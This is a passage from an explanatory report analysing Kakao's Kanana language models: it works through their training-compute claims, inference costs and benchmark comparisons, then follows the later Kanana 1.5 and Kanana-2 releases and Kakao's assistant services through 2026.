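| Yi 1.5 34B | 3.6 trillion | 7.3 × 10²³ | 29% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 6.5 trillion | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 85% |
| **Compared with Essence** | 3.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | |
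| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 trillion | 4.3 × 10²³ | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 79% |

The claim of savings above 50% is therefore correct for the rivals Kakao chose, and it often understates the difference. Flag took less computation than Llama 3.1 8B, which is a quarter of its size. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the same formula and also gets 7.2 × 10²³ for an 8B Llama model. Yi is an exception, but it is a weak competitor that scored only 41.7 on KMMLU when LG tested it.

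Most of the saving in computation came from using less data. Training a 32.5B model directly on 3 trillion tokens would have taken 5.85 × 10²³ floating-point operations, still 53% fewer than EXAONE 3.5 32B. Any company can save money by stopping training early, so the achievement is how well the models performed after so little training. Flag did very well in Korean and respectably in English. The limited training may have hurt its mathematics scores, but EXAONE 3.5 2.4B did better on MATH with less than a fifth of Flag's training computation, which suggests that the cause was the data rather than the amount of computation.

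Kakao also stated that depth up-scaling, the method of adding layers partway through, saved 11.06% compared with training Flag and Essence from scratch. The figure can be reproduced by multiplying billions of parameters by trillions of tokens, since the 6 cancels out:

- With added layers: (26.8 + 8) × 3 + (32.5 + 9.8) × 0.2 = 112.86
- From scratch: (32.5 + 9.8) × 3 = 126.9
- Saving: 1 − 112.86 / 126.9 = 11.06%

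This assumes that the models trained from scratch would have seen 3 trillion tokens. With the 3.2 trillion that Flag and Essence saw, the saving would be 16.6%. Kakao did not train these alternative models, so nobody knows whether they would have been better or worse. Kakao also says that the extra training after adding layers took about 6.67% of all the computing resources. This seems to be a ratio of tokens, 0.2 trillion to 3 trillion. In FLOPs, the share is 7.5%.

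### What Nano's figure leaves out

Kakao's method puts Nano's training compute at 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 4% of the figure for EXAONE 3.5 2.4B. The method counts only the training of the final, pruned model. Kakao says so and treats rivals' distilled models the same way, but the figure greatly understates the compute used to produce Nano.

Kakao first had to make the intermediate 4.5B model, which took about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The 8B teacher also had to process the text in both rounds of distillation, which adds about 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs at two operations per parameter for each token. Including both brings the total to 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs, nearly six times Kakao's figure but still 43% less than training a 2.1B model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens.

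Training the teacher took another 1.44 × 10²³ FLOPs. With that included, Nano took more compute than EXAONE 3.5 2.4B. Essence shares that compute, so the fairest comparison is between whole lineups. Flag, Essence and Nano together took about 7.0 × 10²³ FLOPs, counting the shared 8B model once, which is about 60% less than the 1.76 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for LG's three models.

These totals exclude failed experiments, data preparation and the later training that produced the instruction models. *Kanana* also gives no cost in money or hardware, so "costs" in Kakao's claim means estimated computation. Two companies can pay very different amounts for the same number of FLOPs.

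### Training cost and running cost

For a company with tens of millions of users, the cost of running a model soon matters more than the cost of training it. Essence needs about 19.6 billion operations per token. If each of KakaoTalk's 48.95 million monthly users in South Korea used 1,000 tokens a day, running Essence for five and a half months would take as much computation as training it did.

The published savings are on training, and they don't show that Kanana was cheap to use in Kakao's services. Kanana had no comparable advantage in operations per token. Flag needs about as many as Qwen2.5 32B, and Essence needs about 26% more than EXAONE 3.5 7.8B. EXAONE probably also splits Korean text into fewer tokens, because about half of its tokenizer's vocabulary is Korean, whereas Kanana used Llama 3's tokenizer. However, Kakao would have needed a separate agreement with LG to use EXAONE in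 its services, because the standard licence allowed only research use.

### Outside checks and safety

Kakao ran all the tests of its own models. The page for the released model, Kakao's *kanana nano 2.1b base* (2025), labels its scores as self-reported. Outsiders could download Nano and repeat the tests, but they could not do this for Flag or Essence because Kakao released only the 2.1B models with the report. Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of Nano.

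The closest outside evidence concerns a later version, Kanana 1.5. *KORMo* (2025), a paper about another open Korean model, found Kanana 1.5 stronger than that model in Korean but weaker in English. This fits the pattern in Kakao's tables, but it can't confirm the 2024 lineup's scores.

LG's results allow a partial check of the scores Kakao reported for rival models. For EXAONE 3.5 32B, both companies measured 78.3 on MMLU, and for the 7.8B model they measured 52.4 and 52.09 on KMMLU. EXAONE 3.5 32B did worse in Kakao's comparison of base models, scoring 46.36 on KMMLU, compared with 55.44 when it could reason first. Flag's score differed by only about 2 points between the two tables. Kakao used LG's instruction models in the base-model comparison on the grounds that further training hardly changes multiple-choice scores. That was true of Flag, but Llama 3.1 70B gained 3.5 points on MMLU.

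The comparison doesn't cover safety, although a suitable Korean test was available. LG tested its large, middle and small models on 10,000 questions from a government-provided dataset on bias, hate, illegal acts and sensitive subjects, and reported accuracies of 87.1%, 85.6% and 72.2% respectively. Kakao published no equivalent figures for Flag, Essence or Nano. In August 2026, it published safety results from its own evaluation platform for two later small models, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*.

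## Later versions and use in Kakao's services, 2025 to 2026

In October 2024, Kakao planned to use Essence and Nano in its main services and to release the Kanana assistant as an app separate from KakaoTalk. By late 2026, it had closed the app and was putting its AI features inside KakaoTalk, where small Kanana models work alongside ChatGPT. It had also released two new generations of language models and stopped using the names Flag, Essence and Nano.

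### The Kanana assistant

The assistant had two characters with different memories. Nana served one user and could recall both their group chats and their private conversations. In Kakao's example, when a meeting was arranged in a group chat, Nana would keep track of the date and the things to bring, then remind the user. Kana served a whole group and remembered only the group chats where it was active. It could set and mark quizzes for a study group, or summarise earlier messages for someone who joined late. Nana's wider memory made it more useful, but also let one person's assistant draw on what other people had written.

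Kakao announced a closed beta of the Kanana app, a trial limited to selected users, on 8 May 2025. Over the next year it tried out voice conversation, image generation and specialised characters for jobs such as booking a car service, but the app never left beta. On 15 September 2026, Kakao told users that the app and its PC version would close a month later, as 박 (2026) reported in *카카오, '카나나' 앱·PC 서비스 10월 15일 종료*. The company said the AI market was changing quickly and that it would move the technology and users' feedback into its other AI services. The report gives no user numbers, so it is hard to tell how much low use contributed to the closure. But investors had doubted from the first day that a new app could compete with KakaoTalk, and Kakao ended up concentrating on KakaoTalk itself.

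### ChatGPT and Kanana inside KakaoTalk

Kakao announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, the same month it published the Kanana technical report. The partnership fit Kakao's 2024 policy of combining its own models with outside ones. It led to ChatGPT in Kakao, which gives Kakao's users access to OpenAI's chatbot. The closure of the Kanana app did not affect this service.

Kanana in KakaoTalk, a separate feature, reads the context of a conversation and offers possibly helpful information before the user asks, according to 유 (2026), in *카카오톡 AI가 먼저 말을 건다···챗GPT와 다른 길 가는 '카나나'*. This is a good use for a small model, because noticing that two friends are arranging dinner takes much less knowledge than answering any question a user might ask.

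Kakao uses its own small models in its services. *카카오, '카나나' 경량 언어모델 4종 오픈소스 공개…스마트폰서 구동 가능* (박, 2026) lists Kanana in KakaoTalk, summaries of chats and phone calls, and an AI version of the government's public-service assistant among the services that used them in July 2026. Kakao therefore carried out the small-model part of its 2024 plan, although the list doesn't specify model sizes or versions. There is no similar evidence that Essence, the supposed core of the lineup, reached a major service.

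### Kanana Space

On 13 October 2026, two days before the Kanana app closed, Kakao presented a new assistant called Kanana Space at if(kakao). Users open it anywhere in KakaoTalk by swiping with two fingers. They can speak or type to Ryan, one of Kakao's cartoon characters, to send messages, manage their schedule, search the web or change KakaoTalk's settings.

Much of the demonstration resembled what Kakao had promised for Nana. In one example from *"지난주 아내가 뭐라 했더라?"…카카오, 새 AI 비서 '카나나 스페이스' 공개* (안, 2026), the user asked what his wife had said the week before. The assistant found a message about their daughter's birthday and a request to buy a cake on the way home. It also picked out the work messages from his unread ones, summarised them and wrote a reply.

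Kakao plans to add shopping, gifts, reservations and money transfers. Mistakes would then harm people more than a bad summary does, so users will have to approve messages and payments themselves, as Lee (2026) reported in *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface*.

Kakao began taking applications on the day of the presentation and scheduled a closed beta for December, with wider access to follow in 2027. The beta did not appear to have started by 5 December. In *정신아 "카카오 AI 전략, 답변→실행으로…12월 '카나나 스페이스' 시범 운영"* (2026), 박 reports that chief executive Shina Chung expected Kakao to reach 10 million monthly AI users by the end of the year. The goal for 2030 is more than 20 million daily users. These targets cover Kakao's AI services in general, so they don't show how many people use Kanana models.

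Kakao has said only in general terms which models Kanana Space will use. 정 (2026), in *"15년간 세상 연결한 카톡, AI로 확장"⋯카카오, 신규 AI 서비스·대거 공개*, describes Kanana models as the technology behind Kakao's new services. 변 (2026), in *카카오, 온디바이스용 '카나나-o' 모델 확보…멀티모달 AI 기술 순차 공개*, expects a version of Kanana-o that runs on phones to become part of Kanana Space. Neither report rules out the use of models from outside Kakao.

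| Service | Status in early December 2026 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Kanana assistant | Closed on 15 October | Kakao planned to use Kanana, possibly with other models; actual mix not disclosed |
| ChatGPT in Kakao | Available | OpenAI's |
| Kanana in KakaoTalk | Available | Kakao's small models; versions not stated |
| Chat and call summaries | Available | Kakao's small models; versions not stated |
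| AI public-service assistant | Available | Kakao's small models; versions not stated |
| Kanana Space | Closed beta planned for December | Kanana models; sizes and any outside models not stated |

### Kanana 1.5

Kakao released only the Nano models in February 2025. Later that year it released Kanana 1.5 and allowed commercial use. In *Smarter Than Ever*, Kakao invites researchers and businesses to adapt the models freely and lists function calling and the ability to handle long texts among the improvements.

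The table compares base models from three generations. Kakao ran all the tests, but at different times, so small differences may come from the test settings.

| Test | Flag 32.5B | Kanana 1.5 32.5B | Kanana-2 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.68 | 76.76 | 75.44 |
| KMMLU | 62.10 | 61.56 | 62.15 |
| HAE-RAE | 90.47 | 90.65 | 88.73 |
| GSM8K | 70.05 | 85.14 | 82.71 |
| HumanEval | 51.22 | 75.59 | 75.29 |
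| MBPP | 63.40 | 65.96 | 62.39 |
| Average | 69.15 | 75.94 | 74.45 |

Kanana 1.5 is the same size as Flag and scored about the same on general knowledge and knowledge of Korea. Nearly all of its improvement was in mathematics and programming, where it gained 15 points on GSM8K and 24 on HumanEval. The instruction model also improved on MATH, Flag's weak point, from 57.82 to 77.92. Its score on KoMT-Bench, which tests Korean conversation, fell from 8.06 to 7.94.

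### Kanana-2 and the end of the three names

The first two generations needed a lot of compute for their size because they used every parameter for every token. Kakao (2025) released Kanana-2, a mixture-of-experts model, on 19 December 2025. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token.

Kanana-2 has 48 layers, 47 of which use experts. Each of those 47 layers routes a token to 6 of 128 experts, plus 2 shared experts that process every token. The model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. At two operations per active parameter, it needs roughly 6 billion operations per token, compared with 65 billion for Flag. Its average score in the table is only 1.5 points below that of Kanana 1.5.

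The design saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to be in memory. At two bytes per parameter, 30 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes. That fits on the 80-gigabyte version of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and Kakao (2026) promotes the models as suitable for hardware of that class. Kanana-2 also compresses the record it keeps of earlier text, so long conversations need less memory.

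Kakao added Japanese, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese to the models' existing Korean and English. It also focused on agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. On a test of tool use over several turns, the score more than tripled, from 11.38 for Kanana 1.5 to 35.38, but was still low.

Kakao described the instruction model as on a par with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a similar design. The comparison is fair for the original Qwen model, which Kanana-2 beat on 9 of the 16 tests in Kakao's own table. But Alibaba had already updated its model in July 2025, and Kanana-2 beat the updated version on only 4 tests. Kanana-2's largest lead was on HAE-RAE, where it scored 75.57 to Qwen's 53.41. Qwen was ahead in mathematics, programming and English knowledge, much as it had been against Flag.

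Kakao released four upgraded versions on 20 January 2026. To teach the model to reason, it had added a stage between the initial training and the instruction training. New training can make a model forget Korean and general knowledge it had already learned, so Kakao repeated some of the earlier material during this stage. Kakao claimed clear advantages over the updated Qwen in instruction following, multi-turn tool use, and Korean, but its press release gives no scores.

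Kakao did not use the names Flag, Essence or Nano in its press releases about Kanana-2 or in the names of the released models. The main model is called kanana-2-30b-a3b because it has 30 billion total parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The old names ranked models by a single size, which became less informative once a model could need a lot of memory but little computation.

### Small models for phones

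Kakao released the nearest successors to Nano in July 2026, with 3 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. It trained the 3B model from scratch and made the 1.3B model from it by pruning and distillation, with a 2B model as an intermediate step. Kakao also made a 0.9B model but did not release it.

| Base model | MMLU | KMMLU | HAE-RAE | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano 2.1B | 54.83 | 44.80 | 77.09 | 46.32 | 31.10 | 46.20 |
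| Kanana-2 1.3B | 56.49 | 44.17 | 75.34 | 51.93 | 51.33 | 44.86 |
| Kanana-2 3B | 62.77 | 47.92 | 80.66 | 61.03 | 55.96 | 50.95 |

The 1.3B model has about 60% of Nano's parameters, but it roughly matches Nano in Korean knowledge and is much better at programming. It also needs fewer tokens for the same Korean text because it uses Kanana-2's new tokenizer.

Memory is a particular problem on a phone. As a conversation gets longer, a language model normally stores information about every earlier token in every layer. In the 1.3B model, three out of four layers look back only 1,024 tokens, while the fourth can still use the whole text. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the memory needed compared with an ordinary design is:

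1/4 + 3/4 × 1,024/32,768 = 27.3%

This matches the saving of up to 72.7% that Kakao's *kanana-2-3b-instruct* reports. The saving applies only to the stored conversation, and the model's parameters take up the same space as before.

Kakao claimed that the new models outperformed recent open models of similar size on most benchmarks. Its tables partly support this. The 3B instruction model beat Qwen3.5-2B on 11 of 16 tests, though it is 50% larger. The 3B base model beat Qwen3-1.7B on only 7 of 14 tests. It was 25 points ahead on HAE-RAE but nearly 15 behind on GSM8K, so mathematics was still a weakness.

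Kakao distributes the models under its own Kanana License, which allows commercial use. Kakao says it used no Kakao user data to train these models or Kanana-2. This matters more now that its AI features read people's conversations, but the statement covers only training, not how the services handle those conversations.

### The 155B model

In January 2026, Kakao announced that it was training Kanana-2-155b-a17b, its largest known language model. The model has 155 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as Flag, and its name indicates that it uses 17 billion of them per token. The unfinished model had reached similar results to GLM-4.5-Air-Base, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on MMLU and other major benchmarks with about 40% of the training data. Kakao said it was particularly good at answering questions in Korean and at mathematics. If that holds for the finished model, Kakao will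 have dealt with Flag's main weakness.

Kakao had effectively finished training the model by 6 September 2026, according to Edaily's *카카오, 1550억개 ‘카나나’ 승부수…“외부 AI 의존 벗고 서빙비 낮춘다”* (2026). According to the headline, Kakao aims to end its dependence on outside AI and reduce the cost of serving users. Kakao does not seem to have released the model or published final scores by early December.

A strong model of its own would give Kakao an alternative to buying answers from a company such as OpenAI, but Kakao would still depend on other companies for computing power. Edaily's *GPU 확보부터 학습 안정성까지…카카오가 AWS를 선택한 이유* (2026) describes Amazon Web Services as a core infrastructure partner for training Kakao's models.

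### Choosing a model by difficulty

In 2024, Kakao planned to choose the best or cheapest suitable model for each service. By 2026, it was developing a system that would make the choice for each request. Byung-seok Roh, the head of foundation models, described four levels at the October conference, as 안 (2026) reported in *"말하는 중에도 맞장구 척척"…카카오, 사람처럼 대화하는 AI 개발*:

- A "frontier" model handles problems that need complex reasoning.
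- A "flagship" model handles most services that run on Kakao's servers.
- A small model handles repetitive requests with a clear meaning.
- A model on the phone handles whatever the phone can manage.

Software called the AI Conductor analyses each request and chooses which models and tools to use, and in what order. For a restaurant booking, it might call a search agent, a map agent and then a reservation agent. Roh described the principle as "don't use the largest model for every request".

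The potential savings are large, as an estimate at two operations per active parameter shows:

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 32.5 billion | 32.5 billion | 65 billion |
| Essence | 9.8 billion | 9.8 billion | 19.6 billion |
| Nano | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Kanana-2 155B | 155 billion | 17 billion | 34 billion |
| Kanana-2 30B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
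| Kanana-2 3B | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Kanana-2 1.3B | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 2.6 billion |

Kakao has not published how it divides requests among its models, so the shares in this example are invented. If the 155B model handled 10% of requests, the 30B model handled 60%, and phones handled the rest, Kakao's servers would need an average of 7 billion operations per token, about 80% fewer than if the 155B model handled everything. This assumes that all requests are equally long.

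Kakao wants to process requests on the phone first wherever possible. This speeds up the response and keeps more sensitive information on the device, and some features could work without an internet connection. It also saves Kakao money, because the user's phone does the computing.

The savings depend on how accurately the Conductor classifies requests by difficulty. If it sends a hard request to a small model, the user gets a poor answer, and if it sends an easy one to a larger model than necessary, Kakao pays for computing it didn't need. Kakao has not published the Conductor's error rates. It also hasn't said whether the "frontier" model will be its own 155B model or another company's, so the hardest requests may still go to an outside model.
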